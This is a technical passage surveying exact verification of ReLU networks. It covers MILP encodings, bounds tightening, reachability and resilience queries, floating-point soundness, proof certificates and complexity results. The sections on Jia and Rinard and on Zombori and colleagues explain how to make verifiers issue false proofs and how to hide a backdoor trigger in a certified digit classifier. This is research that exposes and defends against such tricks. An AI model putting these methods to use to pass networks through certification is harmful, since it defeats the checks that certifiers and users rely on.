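Other fields also put trained networks inside optimisation problems. Anderson and colleagues cite work in constraint programming that did this with other techniques. *Scalable Planning with Deep Neural Network Learned Transition Models* (2019) describes HD-MILP-Plan, a planner that uses a ReLU network trained to predict how actions change the state of an environment. The planner compiles the network into a MILP, and a standard solver then finds the best sequence of actions.

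### Tightening the bounds before the search

Interval arithmetic provides the first bounds in both the Munich and the MIT method. Both groups then use the solver itself to improve them.

The Munich method looks back over two layers. It encodes a node and the layers just before it as a small MILP, then maximises and minimises the node's value. Suppose the output y of the absolute-value network feeds a further node, ReLU(y − 1.5). Interval arithmetic puts y in [0, 2], so y − 1.5 lies in [−1.5, 0.5] and the phase is open. Solving the small MILP shows that y never exceeds 1, so y − 1.5 is at most −0.5 and the node is always inactive. The MILPs within a layer are independent of one another, so they can be solved in parallel.

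Tjeng and Tedrake build the MILP one layer at a time and use the unfinished program, which includes all the earlier layers, to bound the nodes of the next layer. This technique was later called progressive bounds tightening. Fischetti and Jo do much the same. For each node, they remove all other nodes in the same and later layers, then solve the remaining program once for its largest output and once for its most negative sum.

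Such a program can itself take a long time to solve. Cheng and colleagues state that their bounds are correct only if the solver reaches the optimum. Fischetti and Jo stop the solver after five minutes if it hasn't finished and use its optimistic estimate, which the true optimum cannot exceed. This estimate is a valid bound, though looser than the optimum.

The Munich group also tells the solver to split first on nodes in the early layers, because they influence all the later ones. It tested these measures on digit classifiers, using queries about the robustness of a single image with a limit of one hour. The table gives a selection:

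| Hidden nodes | Answer | M = 10,000 | M from interval arithmetic | With look-back and branching priorities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Robust | 477.8 s | 186.8 s | 35.1 s |
| 100 | Robust | 516.8 s | 763.9 s | 40.5 s |
| 100 | Robust | 0.3 s | 0.3 s | 18.7 s |
| 100 | Violated | 0.5 s | 0.3 s | 328.3 s |
| 200 | Robust | Timeout | Timeout | 54.3 s |
| 200 | Violated | Timeout | 261.4 s | 3,197.6 s |

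Interval arithmetic alone gave mixed results, and the solver was sometimes slower with it than with a uniform M of 10,000. With the full set of measures, the solver proved robustness for five queries on which it had timed out with both simpler encodings. Two others remained unsolved with every encoding.

However, the full method was slower than interval arithmetic alone on all six of the digit queries that had a violation. A solver may find a counterexample before tight bounds help, but a proof has to exclude every case. Cheng and colleagues accept the slowdown on easy queries because they aim to handle larger networks. They claim a speed-up of about two orders of magnitude over a plain encoding, but the largest that their table establishes is at least 66-fold, on the query that took 54.3 seconds instead of more than an hour.

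Fischetti and Jo isolated the effect of the bounds more cleanly by running the same model with and without tightened bounds, on 100 problems for each of five networks that classify digits. The task in each problem was to find the smallest change to an image that would produce a chosen wrong label, with a time limit of 300 seconds.

| Hidden layers | Solved, basic | Solved, tightened | Mean time, basic | Mean time, tightened |
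|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 8, 8 | 100% | 100% | 1.0 s | 0.6 s |
| 8, 8, 8, 8, 8, 8 | 97% | 100% | 48.2 s | 7.5 s |
| 20, 10, 8, 8 | 64% | 100% | 158.5 s | 12.1 s |
| 20, 10, 8, 8, 8 | 24% | 98% | 263.0 s | 43.9 s |
| 20, 20, 10, 10, 10 | 7% | 67% | 290.9 s | 171.1 s |

The times count each unsolved problem as 300 seconds and exclude the time spent tightening the bounds. Fischetti and Jo tightened the bounds once per network and saved the results, which they could reuse because the bounds hold for every possible image.

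These networks are very small, with at most 70 hidden nodes. A larger network, with six hidden layers of 50, 50, 50, 20, 8 and 8 nodes, took an hour or more to solve. Difficulty does not depend only on the number of nodes. The basic model was easier to solve for the network with six layers of 8 (48 hidden nodes) than for the one with layers of 20, 10, 8 and 8 (46 hidden nodes). Serra and colleagues offer a possible explanation. They prove an upper limit on the number of linear pieces in a ReLU network, and narrow early layers reduce this limit the most.

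### Reachability and a faulty controller

The Imperial College group used the encoding for yes-or-no questions. Lomuscio and Maganti proved that a network can reach an output set O from an input set I exactly when the corresponding MILP has a solution. If some input in I leads to an output in O, the values the network's neurons take on that input give a solution. Conversely, any solution contains an input in I and the output in O that the network computes for it.

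The theorem assumes a "sufficiently large" M, which exists only if the nodes' sums are bounded over the input set. Serra and colleagues make this condition explicit by assuming bounded inputs.

Lomuscio and Maganti applied the method to a standard control problem, balancing a pole on a moving cart. They trained a network with three hidden layers of 16 nodes by reinforcement learning. The network's inputs are the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle and angular velocity. Its two outputs predict the reward for pushing the cart left or right with a force of 10 newtons, and the controller chooses the push with the higher predicted reward.

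The group checked four specifications. In each, the score for pushing right had to exceed the score for pushing left by a given margin.

| Cart position | Pole angle | Required margin | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −5° | 100 | Proved |
| −0.5 to 0.5 | −5° to −4° | 100 | Proved |
| −2 or less | −2° to −1.5° | 10 | Proved |
| −2 or less | −2° to 1° | 10 | Violated |

The specification in the top row fixes all four inputs, so running the network once would have checked it. The other specifications cover infinitely many states.

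In the counterexample to the last specification, the cart is at −2.0, near the left end of the track at −2.4, and moving left. The cart's position and motion call for a push to the right, and so does the pole's slight lean. Lomuscio and Maganti report that the controller pushes left instead, though too weak a preference for pushing right would also have violated the specification. Gurobi found the counterexample in less than a second.

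They also measured how the method scales:

| Task | Layer sizes | 0/1 variables | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pole on a cart | 4, 16, 16, 16, 2 | 31–42 | Up to 0.04 s |
| Mountain car | 2, 50, 190, 3 | 115–118 | Up to 0.06 s |
| Pendulum | 3, 32, 32, 32, 1 | 41–48 | Up to 0.65 s |
| Acrobot (two-link pendulum) | 6, 64, 168, 3 | 152–192 | 0.48–47.28 s |
| Reuters news topics | 1,000, 512, 46 | 526 | 40.30 s |
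| Handwritten digits | 4,608, 128, 10 | 128 | 8.54 s |

The runs on the two largest networks are weaker evidence than the networks' size suggests. In both, the solver only had to find an input that produced an output the group already knew was reachable, so these runs don't test whether it can prove an output unreachable. The Reuters query also fixed all but 50 of the 1,000 inputs. The digit query covered only the last layers of a convolutional network, and the values the solver found there may not correspond to any image. The Acrobot runs are more informative because they show that solving time for the same network can vary a hundredfold with the specification.

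### Maximum resilience

Cheng and colleagues in Munich asked how much disturbance a classifier can tolerate over all possible inputs, not just around a given image. Inputs close to a decision boundary can change label under even a tiny disturbance, so the group considered only inputs that the network classifies with some confidence.

The maximum resilience Φ_m of a class m is defined over the inputs where the probability of m is at least α times that of every other class. It is the smallest total change to any such input that makes at least k other classes at least as probable as m, where the total change is the sum of the absolute changes to all the input values. The experiments use k = 2. The resilience of the whole network is the smallest Φ_m over all classes.

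Like the Reluplex test of global robustness, the problem contains two linked copies of the network. The solver minimises the total change between their inputs. Three parts of the problem need a translation into linear constraints:

- **Absolute values.** For each change ε, a new variable must be at least ε and at least −ε. Minimising the total pushes it down to the absolute value of ε.
- **Probabilities.** The output layer is a softmax, which turns a score s_i into the probability e^(s_i) divided by the sum of all such terms. The denominator is the same for every class, so the condition on α becomes e^(s_m) ≥ α·e^(s_i). Taking logarithms gives s_m ≥ ln α + s_i, which is linear and involves no approximation.
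- **The choice of k classes.** Each other class gets a 0/1 variable. The variables must add up to at least k, and a big-M constraint enforces the comparison with m for every class selected.

Cheng and colleagues state that α = 25 restricts the analysis to inputs classified with a probability above 0.95. This is true for two classes, where the minimum probability is 25/26. But with ten classes, the other nine can each have 1/25 of the leading probability, so the minimum is 25/34, or about 0.74.

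The method first finds one sufficiently confident input and computes the smallest change for that input alone. The size of this change is an upper limit on Φ_m, so the solver can discard anything larger.

| Network | Inputs | Hidden nodes | α | Φ_m | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game agent | 27 | 15 | 1.1 | 0.15 | 0.4 s |
| Game agent | 27 | 15 | 1.7 | 1.27 | 0.1 s |
| Highway driving | 30 | 70 | 4.0 | 11.35 | 421.6 s |
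| Highway driving | 30 | 70 | 78.0 | 69.91 | 86.4 s |
| Highway driving | 45 | 70 | 13.5 | 7.62 | 124.5 s |
| Highway driving | 60 | 70 | 2.3 | 0.81 | 2,246.8 s |

Full resilience was thus computed for networks with up to 70 hidden nodes, while single-image queries were solved for digit classifiers with up to 200. The driving networks also required 360 parallel threads. On single-image queries for a 200-node network, adding threads helped up to 32, but not from 32 to 64.

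Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that the larger cases sometimes depended on a high α, which makes the search easier by excluding inputs that the network classifies with less confidence. The guarantee does not cover those excluded inputs.

### The nearest misclassified image

Tjeng and Tedrake instead start from one image and search for the closest image that the network assigns to a chosen wrong class. As it runs, the solver tracks the distance to the closest such image found so far and a distance within which it has proved that none exists. When the two distances are equal, the image found is provably the closest.

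They took ten digit images, one per label, and all nine wrong classes for each, which gives 90 problems per network. For a network with hidden layers of 40 and 20 nodes, the median time was 17 seconds and the longest about an hour. For a network with three layers of 24 nodes, the median was 19 minutes and the longest almost 11 hours. In the ten slowest cases, the solver had found an image within 10% of the optimal distance after 300 seconds. It spent most of the remaining time closing this gap and proving that nothing closer existed.

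Fischetti and Jo posed a similar problem but imposed conditions on the result. They required the wrong digit's score to be at least 20% higher than any other, and changing two or three pixels was often enough. When they limited each pixel's change to 0.2, on a scale from 0 to 1, the solver had to alter more pixels. Each condition added only a few linear constraints.

Changes to individual pixels are unlikely in natural images, so Tjeng and Tedrake also searched over blurred versions of the image. A blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of the 5 × 5 pixels around it. The image is fixed and only the weights vary, so every blurred pixel is a linear function of the weights. The search has 24 free parameters instead of 784. Each blurred pixel also lies between the smallest and largest values in its 5 × 5 window, which gives tighter bounds for the whole network.

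The median time for the three-layer network fell from 19 minutes to 4.9 seconds, so the group could test 500 images against nine wrong classes each. Some blur produced the chosen wrong class in 43% of the 4,500 cases for the two-layer network and 47% for the three-layer network. In the two-layer network, a suitable blur turned all fifty 1s into 8s, but only one of the fifty 8s into a 1. For a small fraction of the images, the solver proved that no blur of this kind could change the label, although neither network had been trained to resist blurring.

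### Leaving only the hard step to the solver

A single MILP can also compute the largest output of a network over a set of inputs, but this can be slow. Dutta and colleagues' tool Sherlock uses the MILP solver only when a faster search stops making progress. The search starts from any input in the set and follows the gradient upwards. As long as no node changes phase, the network is linear, so each step is a linear program. When the output stops rising, the MILP solver checks whether any input in the set gives an output higher by at least a tolerance δ. If one does, the search continues from that input; otherwise, the current value plus δ is a proven upper bound.

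In the absolute-value network with x in [−1, 0.5], a search that starts at x = 0.2 climbs to x = 0.5, where y = 0.5. With δ = 0.001, the solver then looks for y ≥ 0.501 and may return x = −0.7. From there the search climbs to x = −1, where y = 1. The solver finds no input with y ≥ 1.001, so Sherlock returns 1.001 as the upper bound. Every round raises the value by at least δ, so the procedure must finish. The result exceeds the true maximum by at most δ.

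For a controller with three inputs and hidden layers of 300 and 200 nodes, Sherlock proved that the output stays between −2.69 and 3.01. Its results on other networks show that the number of nodes alone is a poor guide to difficulty. It took just under ten minutes on a trained network with 1,500 nodes and two inputs. On random networks with 250 nodes and ten inputs, it solved 99 out of 100 within 20 minutes when about 5% of the weights were non-zero, but none when about half were.

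## What a "verified" answer guaranteed

Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it. An UNSAT or "safe" answer can't be checked this way, so it is only as reliable as the method that produced it. The Reluplex and DLV teams disagreed in print about how far such answers could be trusted.

### Points or a continuous region

Katz and colleagues objected that DLV replaces an infinite neighbourhood with a finite set of points. A "safe" answer from DLV therefore holds only if these points correctly represent the region, whereas Reluplex can rule out irregularities between them. Huang and colleagues replied in a revised version of the DLV paper. They granted that Reluplex handles more general properties, but wrote that the benefits of reasoning about continuous spaces were "not yet clear". They also doubted that encoding the whole network would scale from 300 ReLU nodes to the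 630,016 in their digit classifier.

The argument for DLV's use of finite sets is that digital images are discrete, and it has some force. Suppose a sensor sends only multiples of 0.2 to the absolute-value network, which labels an input "large" when |x| ≥ 0.5. At x = 0.8 with δ = 0.35, the region runs from 0.45 to 1.15. A continuous verifier would report a violation, such as x = 0.45. But the sensor can send only 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0 from this region, and all three are "large", so the violation is a false alarm for this sensor.

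To benefit from this, DLV would have to test every image in the region. Huang and colleagues call a search in unit steps exhaustive but impractical, and concede that verification takes too much computation for larger images. Most of their image experiments instead took steps of 1 in a hidden layer, which the discreteness of pixels doesn't justify.

Huang and colleagues based their remark about continuous spaces on a different argument, citing work by Ian Goodfellow and others that linear behaviour in a high-dimensional space is enough to cause misclassifications. If a network were linear throughout a box, testing all the corners would amount to a proof, because the correct label's lead over any other label would be a linear function, and a linear function that is positive at every corner is positive everywhere in the box.

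A ReLU network stops being linear where a node changes phase. Reluplex and Planet track these changes between points, but DLV does not. In the DLV paper's own example, nine test points miss a change of class, which is the kind of error the Stanford group was worried about.

The doubt about scale was reasonable in 2017, when one Reluplex proof for a 300-node network took 50 hours. But DLV only ran the 630,016-node network on selected points, which takes little computation even for a large network, and did not prove anything about all the nodes.

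Exact methods later worked on convolutional image classifiers. MIPVerify, which grew out of Tjeng and Tedrake's mixed-integer encoding, checked a digit classifier on the whole MNIST test set. For 4.38% of the images, the network misclassified at least one input whose pixels each differed from the image's by at most 0.1, as Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021) recount in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*. That network has fewer than 5,000 ReLU nodes, though, and its developers had trained it to be robust.

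### Whether DLV counts as exact

Huang and colleagues call their layer-by-layer analysis sound, and complete if the manipulations are minimal. These terms can mislead readers used to other verifiers, because here they describe a search for misclassified images, and completeness means missing none. A verifier that misses one and reports "safe" is unsound in the usual sense, since it claims to have proved a false property. A "safe" answer is therefore guaranteed to be true only if the manipulations are minimal.

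DLV is exact for the region it searches if it uses minimal manipulations and searches exhaustively. In practice it takes shortcuts, and a "safe" answer then establishes only that the label stays the same at the tested points.

Later authors have classified DLV differently:

- Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, list it among the complete verifiers, next to Reluplex and Planet.
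- Zombori and colleagues leave it out of their examples of complete verifiers, which include Reluplex and several mixed-integer methods. They don't present the list as exhaustive.
- Ehlers describes it as partially based on discretisation and focused on robustness testing.
- The 2018 survey by Huang, Kroening and colleagues puts it in a different group from Reluplex and Planet.

Jia and Rinard's label fits the theorem about minimal manipulations. It doesn't fit the tool as the Oxford group ran it on images.

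DLV had one advantage over its rivals in that it ran each candidate image through the actual network code, so its result for that image accounted for any rounding in that code. Reluplex covered every point of the region, but it analysed an idealised network that computes with exact real numbers, and the Reluplex program itself used inexact arithmetic.

### Exact on paper, rounded in the program

Computers usually store real numbers in floating-point form, with a fixed number of significant digits. Double precision keeps 53 binary digits, or about 16 decimal ones. Zombori and colleagues give the example 10^20 + 2020 − 10^20. A computer working from left to right gets 0, because 2020 is too small to register when added to 10^20, but it gets 2020 if it subtracts first.

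In a verifier, a rounding error can make a set of constraints look contradictory when it has a solution. The solver then discards a case that contains a counterexample, and may answer UNSAT as a result. Computing with exact fractions would prevent this, but Katz and colleagues put the slowdown at a factor of ten or more. A large network can require millions of pivots, and each pivot multiplies and divides fractions whose numerators and denominators may be very long.

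Reluplex used double-precision arithmetic with safeguards against rounding error. Where possible, it avoided pivots that divide by extremely small numbers. After every 5,000 pivots, it measured the accumulated error by putting the current values into the original equations, recalculating the variables on the left-hand side and adding up the differences from their stored values. If the total exceeded 10^-6, the program rebuilt the tableau from the original one by a short series of pivots. Most of the aircraft experiments needed two rebuilds or fewer.

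Katz and colleagues say this increases confidence but does not guarantee soundness. The rebuilding uses floating-point numbers. The check also tests the variables' current values, whereas an UNSAT answer depends on bounds the solver derived from the tableau, possibly between two checks.

Planet's only safeguard against rounding errors was simpler. It treated one node's value as smaller than another's only if they differed by at least 0.0001. Ehlers considered this margin sufficient for his experiments because the networks' weights tended not to take extreme values. He also saw no disagreement with Yices, an SMT solver that uses exact arithmetic. That is useful evidence, but only for the queries that Yices finished, and Ehlers doesn't claim a guarantee for other networks.

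Lomuscio and Maganti warned that ignoring rounding could make a "safe" answer unsound, and they added a non-negative variable ε to each node's constraints to let its output differ slightly from the correct value. The solver minimised the sum of these variables, which could not exceed 10^-6, or 10^-4 for networks with binary inputs.

This loosens the problem in the safer direction, toward false alarms rather than missed violations. Suppose a violation in the absolute-value network requires y ≥ 1.0000005, with x in [−1, 1]. The true maximum is 1, but with ε = 0.0000005 at node a, the solver can report a violation at x = 1. Running the network on that input reveals the false alarm. A missed violation couldn't be checked this way, because the solver would return no input to run.

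Lomuscio and Maganti present the ε terms as a way around the rounding problem. But they chose the limit by comparing it with the precision of 32-bit numbers, without calculating how much error their networks or Gurobi could accumulate. The method makes a wrong "unreachable" answer less likely but still possible. Of the three groups, only the Stanford group says explicitly that its safeguard gives no guarantee.

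### Finding images that a proof had excluded

The worry turned out to be justified. Jia and Rinard cite large benchmarks on which Reluplex and MIPVerify occasionally gave wrong results, and they developed a method for producing such errors deliberately. They attacked MIPVerify on ordinary trained networks, one for MNIST and one for CIFAR-10. Their method has three steps:

1. Darken an image until MIPVerify only just calls the network robust around it. A further change in brightness of less than one part in ten million would reverse the answer.
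2. Use MIPVerify to find the point in the neighbourhood where the correct label has the smallest lead.
3. Make random changes of at most 0.0000002 to the pixels there, and keep those that reduce the lead, until the running network gives a different label.

The third step works because of rounding. When Jia and Rinard changed one pixel by less than a millionth, the outputs fluctuated irregularly, even though no ReLU changed phase. In exact arithmetic, the outputs would have changed linearly.

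They tested 32 images from each dataset with five PyTorch implementations of a convolutional layer. The table shows how often they found a misclassified image in a neighbourhood that MIPVerify had verified to contain none.

| Computation of the convolution | MNIST (of 32) | CIFAR-10 (of 32) |
|---|---|---|
| CPU, matrix multiplication | 2 | 16 |
| CPU, PyTorch default | 3 | 12 |
| GPU, matrix multiplication | 1 | 7 |
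| GPU, implicit matrix multiplication | 3 | 6 |
| GPU, Winograd algorithm | 7 | 25 |

The attack succeeded in 82 of 320 cases. In 18 of these, the running network already misclassified the point produced by the second step, before any random changes. The Winograd algorithm, which is faster but less precise, was the easiest to attack.

The rate is weak evidence about ordinary images, because Jia and Rinard chose the brightness so that the proof would hold by the narrowest possible margin. They reject the remedy of verifying a radius of 0.1 and claiming only 0.09999, because nothing guarantees that the error stays within the difference, and the network's designer can enlarge the error at will.

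Exactness makes a verifier more vulnerable to rounding error. Jia and Rinard ran CROWN, an incomplete verifier, on the same digit images. It proved robustness for 29 of the 32 originals but for none of the darkened versions, because its looser bounds happened to leave enough margin to absorb the rounding error. But Jia and Rinard also deliberately constructed a network for which CROWN gave a false proof.

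### A network designed to deceive the verifier

Zombori and colleagues assumed an attacker who submits a network for certification. The network's central node adds a huge number ω, its negative −ω, and 1. When the network runs, it adds the 1 last, so the node outputs 1. If the solver adds the 1 to ω before subtracting ω, rounding removes the 1 and the node outputs 0. The node therefore acts as a switch that is on when the network runs but off in the verifier's calculation.

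They tested 17 values of ω, from 2^54 to 2^70, each with 500 random values of another parameter. MIPVerify declared the property proved in every case, although the property was false. This happened with Gurobi, CPLEX and GLPK, the library on which both Reluplex and Planet were built. The same network might not fool those two tools, because they use GLPK differently.

A weight of 2^54 would be easy to spot, so the group also spread it over 20 or 50 layers. With 20 layers, the weights along the path average about 6.5. MIPVerify still gave the wrong answer for every network with ω above 2^54 and for more than 90% of those with ω equal to 2^54.

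The group then used the switch as a hidden trigger in the digit classifier for which MIPVerify had reported 4.38%. If the top left pixel is brighter than 0.05, the altered network adds one to its answer, so that a 3 becomes a 4. That pixel is black in every MNIST image, so normal tests would never set off the trigger. But the allowed change of 0.1 is enough to set it off, so the correct figure was 100%, while MIPVerify again reported 4.38%.

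Making a small random change to every weight defends against this trick, because ω and −ω then no longer cancel. About half the time, the change leaves the switch permanently off. Otherwise the switch still works, but the verifier can detect it. With relative changes of up to one part in a billion, the classifier's accuracy stayed at 98.11%, and MIPVerify detected the trigger for 98.3% of the test images. Zombori and colleagues expect that other numerical attacks would defeat this defence.

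### The network that actually runs

More precise arithmetic in the verifier would not ensure that a proof holds for the deployed network, because that network rounds too. Its result depends on the order of the additions, and a parallel computer may add the terms in any of an enormous number of orders. A proof about the exact network therefore describes a slightly different function from the one the deployed program computes. An attacker can exploit this difference even if the verifier makes no errors, by building a network that behaves well in full precision but swaps its classes in one particular deployment.

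Wrong proofs are also hard to notice. *Testing Neural Network Verifiers* (2024) notes that the usual benchmarks have no known correct answers. If one tool claims to have proved a property and no other tool finds a counterexample, nobody can tell whether the proof is right. The 2026 competition deducts 150 points for an error, but this deters errors only where someone can demonstrate them. The 2024 paper therefore proposes a benchmark with hidden counterexamples, so that any claimed proof is known to be wrong.

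### Certificates and their price

In 2017, Katz and colleagues named two possible remedies: repeating the solver's floating-point work in exact arithmetic, and producing proofs that a separate program could check. With the second, nobody needs to trust the solver. *Proof-Carrying PWL Verification for ReLU Networks* (Gokavarapu, 2025) develops such a scheme, with certificates made of fractions.

A certificate of this kind contains one multiplier for each constraint. It proves that the constraints contradict one another if the multipliers are non-negative and the weighted sum of the constraints reduces to an impossible statement, such as 0 ≤ −1. Take the absolute-value network with Planet's triangle constraints and a violation that requires y ≥ 1.2:

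| Constraint | Multiplier |
|---|---|
| a − x/2 ≤ 1/2 | 1 |
| b + x/2 ≤ 1/2 | 1 |
| y − a − b ≤ 0 | 1 |
| −y ≤ −6/5 | 1 |

Adding the four lines cancels every variable on the left and gives 0 ≤ −1/5, which is false, so no violation exists. A checker only has to multiply, add and compare fractions, regardless of how the solver found the multipliers.

A similar certificate justifies a tightened bound by giving multipliers that combine existing constraints into that bound. A verifier can record a certificate for each bound it derives and each case it discards, and the certificates for all the cases together prove the whole property.

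One drawback of such a record is its size. Reluplex averaged about 37,000 splits per proof of the first aircraft property, so a comparable proof could contain tens of thousands of certificates, plus those for derived bounds. Gokavarapu shows that a certificate of contradiction needs at most one more non-zero multiplier than there are variables. An ACAS Xu network has 610 variables (five inputs, 300 sums, 300 hidden outputs and five scores), so the limit is 611.

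A floating-point solver returns approximate multipliers, and the checker rejects the certificate if the variables don't cancel exactly. The verifier must then find nearby fractions that do cancel. If it can't, a valid proof is lost, but the checker still won't accept a false one.

Exact mixed-integer solvers are another option, but Jia and Rinard doubt that they would be fast enough. Each node's bounds would also have to be calculated exactly beforehand, which existing verifiers did not attempt. A less computationally demanding variant always rounds bounds outwards, so errors can only loosen them. The resulting guarantee covers the deployed network only if the calculation allows for that network's own rounding, and switching to the Winograd algorithm or to less precise hardware can invalidate it.

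Another option is to change the network so that rounding errors can be removed. If every node value is a multiple of one fixed number and every weight a multiple of another, all the sums fall on a regular grid. Suppose the grid spacing is 0.01 and the computer's error never exceeds 0.004. A computed sum of 0.7332 must then come from an exact sum of 0.73, and rounding to the grid restores that value, so the running network is identical to the verified one. This method restricts the choice of network, and Jia and Rinard noted that researchers had studied robust training much less for such networks than for ordinary ones.

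For an ordinary network, a certificate must prove that the correct label leads by more than rounding error could erase. If rounding can shift each score by up to 0.001, that lead must exceed 0.002 in exact arithmetic for the proof to apply to the deployed program. Someone must first establish the 0.001 bound for that program and its hardware, and Jia and Rinard consider it extremely challenging to find a bound that is both tight and reliable.

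## Purpose-built search or a general solver: what the comparisons showed

The Stanford and Bremen groups built their own search programs because general solvers had performed badly on neural networks. The mixed-integer groups kept the general solver and worked on the encoding. Complexity theory gives no reason to prefer either approach, so the choice between them had to rest on timings. The first timings were hard to compare because each group used different networks, encodings and arithmetic.

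### Why theory cannot decide

A problem is in NP if every "yes" answer has a certificate that a computer can check in polynomial time, meaning a number of steps limited by a fixed power of the problem's size. A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP has a polynomial-time translation into it, and NP-complete if it is also in NP itself. Nobody has found a polynomial-time method for any NP-complete problem.

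Katz and colleagues argued in 2017 that the search for a violation in a ReLU network is NP-complete. To show that it is NP-hard, they translated the problem 3-SAT into it. The 3-SAT problem asks whether some choice of true/false values satisfies a list of clauses with three literals each, where a literal is a variable or its negation. With 1 for true and 0 for false, three small network parts, called gadgets, are enough:

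- **Negation:** the value 1 − x is 0 when x is 1, and 1 when x is 0.
- **Clause:** for literals with values q1, q2 and q3, a ReLU node computes y = 1 − max(0, 1 − (q1 + q2 + q3)).
- **Conjunction:** a last node adds the outputs of all the clauses, and the total must equal the number of clauses.

If all three literals are false, their sum is 0 and y is 0. If at least one is true, y is exactly 1. Without the ReLU, a clause with three true literals could make up for a false clause elsewhere.

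*Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) uses a formula with three clauses: "p or q or r", "not p or q or not r" and "not q or r or s". With p and r true and q and s false, the clauses equal 1, 0 and 1, which add up to 2 instead of the required 3. If q is also true, all three clauses equal 1, so the formula has a solution.

The translation works only if the inputs are 0 or 1, but a network accepts any real number. If every input is 0.5, every literal is 0.5, so each clause sums to 1.5 and outputs 1. The verifier would then find a "solution" to every formula, including those that have none. Linear constraints on the inputs cannot prevent this, because any linear constraint that permits both 0 and 1 also permits everything between them.

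Katz and colleagues therefore added another gadget for each input, which computes max(0, ε − x) + max(0, x − 1 + ε) for a very small ε. They required its output to lie between 0 and ε, and claimed that only inputs within ε of 0 or 1 pass this test. In fact, every input from 0 to 1 passes, as Sälzer and Lange (2021) point out in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*. For example, with ε = 0.01 and x = 0.5, both terms are 0, so the input passes.

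Their repair uses the gadget

z = max(0, ½ − x) + max(0, x − ½) − ½

and requires z = 0. The first two terms are the absolute-value network applied to x − ½, so z = |x − ½| − ½, which is 0 only when x is 0 or 1. Katz's group had meanwhile repaired the gadget in a different way in its extended paper.

The other half of the proof, that the problem is in NP, also had a gap. Katz and colleagues proposed the violating input as the certificate, since running the network on it confirms the violation. But a certificate must be short, and a real number may have infinitely many digits. Neither the original paper nor the extended one explains why a violation with a short description must exist.

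Sälzer and Lange instead use the phases as the certificate, which takes one bit per ReLU node. Fixing the phases leaves a linear program, which is solvable in polynomial time. In the 2022 version, they also recover the original argument. If a linear program with rational coefficients has a solution, it has one of polynomial size, so a short violating input does exist.

This proof shows that the difficulty comes from the ReLU phases. If the number of ReLU nodes stays below a fixed limit, the problem can be solved in polynomial time, however many inputs or linear nodes the network has. Fixing phases before the search therefore helps every kind of solver.

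The problem remains NP-hard when the network is simplified in other ways. Sälzer and Lange prove this for networks with a single hidden layer and one output. For a formula with n variables and m clauses, their network has 2n + m ReLU nodes. Its output adds up |x − ½| over all the variables and subtracts 1 for each false clause, so it reaches n/2 only if every variable is 0 or 1 and every clause is true. The problem is also NP-hard if every weight and bias is either 0, a fixed negative value or a fixed positive value.

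Mixed-integer programming is NP-complete too, so translating a network into a MILP doesn't change its worst-case difficulty. The NP-completeness theorem also can't be used to predict how long a solver will take on a trained network, which is unlikely to resemble an encoded logic formula. Bunel and colleagues conclude that a meaningful comparison has to be experimental.

### Eight easy queries

Katz and colleagues made the first such comparison. They arbitrarily chose two of the ACAS Xu networks and ran eight queries, each testing whether one output score can reach a given value. All eight had solutions. They gave each solver four hours per query.

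| Solver | Type | Queries solved | Time per solved query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reluplex | Purpose-built | 8 | 2 to 93 s |
| Gurobi | Linear and mixed-integer | 3 | 1 s |
| Yices | SMT | 2 | 1 s and 37 s |
| MathSAT | SMT | 2 | 2,040 s and 9,780 s |
| Z3 | SMT | 0 | – |
| CVC4 | SMT | 0 | – |

The Stanford group attributed the SMT solvers' poor results to their lack of direct support for ReLUs and their use of exact arithmetic. Exact arithmetic explains some of the gap, but a solver ten or even a hundred times slower would still have finished most of these queries within four hours.

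Gurobi uses floating-point numbers, so its failures need another explanation. It was faster than Reluplex on the three queries it solved. According to its logs, it finished quickly when it could avoid splitting cases and timed out otherwise. Gurobi's search may be weak, but a loose encoding could produce the same pattern because each split would rule out very little.

The test also included only queries with solutions, so the solvers never had to prove that a query had none. Reluplex later produced many such proofs for the aircraft networks, but the group reports no attempt to obtain the same proofs from Gurobi.

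### Gurobi with Planet's constraints

Ehlers compared Planet with Yices and Gurobi, which had done best in the Stanford test. He trained a network to predict whether two vehicles on curved paths would collide. Its six inputs describe the vehicles' relative position, the second vehicle's speed and starting direction, and how fast each vehicle turns. The network has a layer of 40 linear nodes, a max-pooling layer and 21 ReLU nodes.

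For each of 100 training examples, Ehlers measured how far the inputs could change without changing the predicted label. He repeatedly halved the range of possible distances, which produced 500 queries in total, each with a one-hour time limit. Some queries involved distances very close to the one at which the label changes, where a solver can most easily go wrong.

On their own, Yices and Gurobi took too long for practical use. Ehlers then gave both solvers the linear constraints that Planet computes before its search. Yices improved but remained slower than Planet. Gurobi became slightly faster than Planet on most queries, even counting the time Planet needed to compute the constraints.

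Adding the relaxation changed Gurobi from impractical to competitive. For this network, the relaxation was therefore Planet's main advantage over plain Gurobi, and Planet's SAT-based search was not essential.

The result leaves open whether Gurobi's search is better than Planet's. Planet spent most of its time solving linear programs with the free library GLPK, while Gurobi is a highly optimised commercial product, so Planet could have lost even if its search was better. Running Planet with Gurobi as its LP solver would have separated the effect of the search from that of the LP solver, but Ehlers reports no such run. He also notes that the comparison is unfair to Yices, which uses exact arithmetic.

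Gurobi with the added constraints timed out after four hours on the digit query with a margin of 35, as did Planet.

### The dispute over the baseline

Lomuscio and Maganti objected to how the Stanford group had used Gurobi. They noted that the Reluplex paper mentions no optimisation of this baseline, and judged from the paper's results that the baseline performed much worse than their own encoding. They stressed that their encoding needs only one 0/1 variable per node. They wrote that the Stanford analysis covered at most 300 ReLUs, while their method handled more than 500 "with ease".

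The numbers 300 and 500 don't measure the same difficulty. The 500 figure comes from the Reuters query, which had a known solution and used a network with one hidden layer. An ACAS Xu network has six hidden layers, and loose bounds in one layer make the bounds in the next even looser.

Lomuscio and Maganti did not test directly against Reluplex, writing that an in-depth comparison would have to wait until the Stanford group released all its data. Their criticism of the baseline was reasonable, but they could not show that a better encoding would have solved the five queries on which Gurobi timed out.

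### One algorithm behind the tools

In November 2017, Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues at Oxford and DeepMind released *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, which compares verifiers including Reluplex, Planet and a mixed-integer encoding. The paper first describes all the tools as versions of branch and bound.

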